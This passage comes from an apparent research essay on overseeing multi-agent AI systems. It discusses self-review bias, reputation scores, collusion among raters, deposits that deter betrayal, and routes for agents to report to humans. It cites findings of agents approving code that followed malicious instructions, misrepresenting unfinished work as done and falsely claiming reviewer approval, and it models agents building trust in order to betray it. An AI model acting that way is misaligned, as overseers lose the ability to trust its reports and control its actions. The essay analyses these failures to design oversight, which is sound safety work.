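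The difference was large enough to affect decisions. Models rated a correct code change above a faulty one about 99% of the time in new conversations, but 89% of the time when they rated a change in the same response in which they had written it. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest for work a model had just produced, so a developer who tests a reviewer only on prepared examples may overestimate its reliability.

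### The case for reputation scores

Reviewers can't examine everything with equal care. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), earlier research found that a contributor's history and relationships affect whether software projects accept proposed changes and how quickly. Reputation scores could similarly help overseers decide which agents need more scrutiny. Overseers could then send an unreliable agent's work to more reviewers and keep the agent away from sensitive systems.

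A lasting record can help even if agents don't care about their scores. Yang and colleagues' penalties, for example, helped by steering buyers away from dishonest sellers. It also helps investigators trace what an agent did, which is difficult when anyone can post under any name.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose a system in which a central authority issues each agent a certificate and the agent signs a record of everything it does. Each agent's reputation score combines how often it finishes tasks, how punctual it is, what resources it contributes and whether its records are consistent, with recent conduct counting for more. Agents also rate each other. An agent caught giving dishonest ratings loses a deposit and some of its reputation, and may lose its place in future teams.

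Hu and colleagues tested how well the wider system detected attacks and how quickly it processed records. They didn't test whether the scores improved agents' conduct or withstood manipulation. They acknowledge that a signature proves who submitted a record, but not that the record is true.

### How scores fail

A reputation score is only as reliable as the identity it is attached to. Giving new agents little access at first reduces the incentive to escape a bad record by taking a new name, but it also holds back honest newcomers. The registry should also record when an operator replaces the model behind an agent, and the new version should have to earn back some of the old one's access. If a human operator were answerable for every identity, there would still be someone to penalize after an agent's session ended.

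Identity also affects who should be allowed to rate. Suppose seven honest raters give an agent 0.4 out of 1, and three colluding raters give it 1. The average is 0.58, but the median is still 0.4. The median resists collusion as long as the colluders are a minority, but an overseer can't assume they are if one operator can register any number of raters. Limiting ratings to agents that have worked with the agent they rate would help, but peers may still be too generous. On Moltbook, even the accounts with the most harmful posts received hundreds of upvotes for every downvote. Checkable results, such as whether code still works a month later, are probably better evidence than peers' opinions.

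Decay, which gives older jobs less weight in an agent's score, helps overseers notice that an agent has gradually become less reliable, but it doesn't protect against an agent that builds trust in order to betray it. Suppose each job is rated from 0 to 1, and the new score is d times the old score plus 1 − d times the latest rating. An agent with a long perfect record then betrays its users once and is rated 0 for that job. If d = 0.99, its score drops only to 0.99. If d = 0.9, its score drops to 0.9, but 20 good jobs bring it back to about 0.99.

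For that, overseers need to limit what an agent can gain from a single betrayal. Let G be that gain, q the chance of detection, V the value of the future work the agent would lose, and D a deposit it would forfeit. Betrayal doesn't pay if

q × (V + D) ≥ G.

If q is 0.5 and V is 20, an agent with no deposit has no incentive to betray anyone for a gain of 10 or less. If betrayal would gain the agent 30, the deposit would need to be 40. If the agent is also about to retire, V falls to zero and the deposit would need to be 60. Some harms are too serious for any deposit to cover, and an agent may not respond to incentives at all, so dangerous actions should still require approval even when the agent has a high score.

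Scores can also give agents the wrong goal. An agent scored on its completion rate may avoid difficult jobs or report unfinished ones as finished. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. A score based on agents' own reports would have rewarded this.

Scores also conflict with blind review, because a reviewer who sees an author's high score may review the work less strictly. Overseers can avoid this by hiding the score from reviewers and using it to decide how many reviewers a piece of work needs.

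### Private answers, rotated roles and a route to humans

To reduce copying, an overseer can collect each reviewer's answer privately before any discussion. The reviewers can still learn from each other and revise their answers afterwards, but the overseer keeps both versions and can ask a human to look at any objection that was dropped.

If one agent is always the senior reviewer, its blind spots affect every decision. Rotating who holds the title, or who speaks first, makes it less likely that the same kind of error gets through every time. Rotation doesn't make the reviewers independent, though. If three reviewers would each miss 20% of errors alone, and two of them always copy whoever goes first, the group will still miss 20%.

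The evidence for these measures varies a lot.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hiding the author's rank | Tested in part: changing the stated author changed some AI reviewers' scores (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) |
| Reviewing in a new conversation | Tested: models judged their own work less leniently (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Private answers before discussion | Indirect: models gave correct answers alone, then abandoned many after reading their peers' (Qu and colleagues) |
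| Rotating roles | Indirect: swapping ranks changed how often one model deferred (Barkett) |
| Reputation scores | Tested in part: penalties protected buyers in simulated markets (Yang and colleagues) |
| A route for reporting to humans | Indirect: worried agents on the message board told each other, but no human (Wijk and colleagues) |

The message board shows why agents need a clear way to reach a human. If an agent raises a concern only with other agents, the peers who judge it may be involved in the problem. An agent's instructions should therefore name a person to contact and make clear that the agent doesn't need consent from its teammates or coordinator to do so. Reports also shouldn't pass through the agent they concern. In some sessions Zhang studied, agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, so overseers should get approvals directly from the reviewer.

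A reputation score could discourage agents from reporting mistakes, whether their own or others'. If admitting a mistake lowers an agent's score as much as having it discovered, the agent has a reason to stay silent, because the mistake might never be found. Overseers could penalise agents less for mistakes they report themselves, and not penalise them for honest reports about others that turn out to be wrong.

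Who receives the report may matter too. Labelbox, a company that supplies data for AI training, designed an experiment in which models must report their own misbehaviour. In one version, they can choose between an AI monitor and a human, and in another, between an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead humans. Researchers could also test whether the rank of the misbehaving agent matters. A teammate would break the same harmless rule in every run, but be described as a trainee in half the runs and as the team's leader in the rest. If agents report the trainee more often, overseers will hear less about misbehaviour by the most influential agents.
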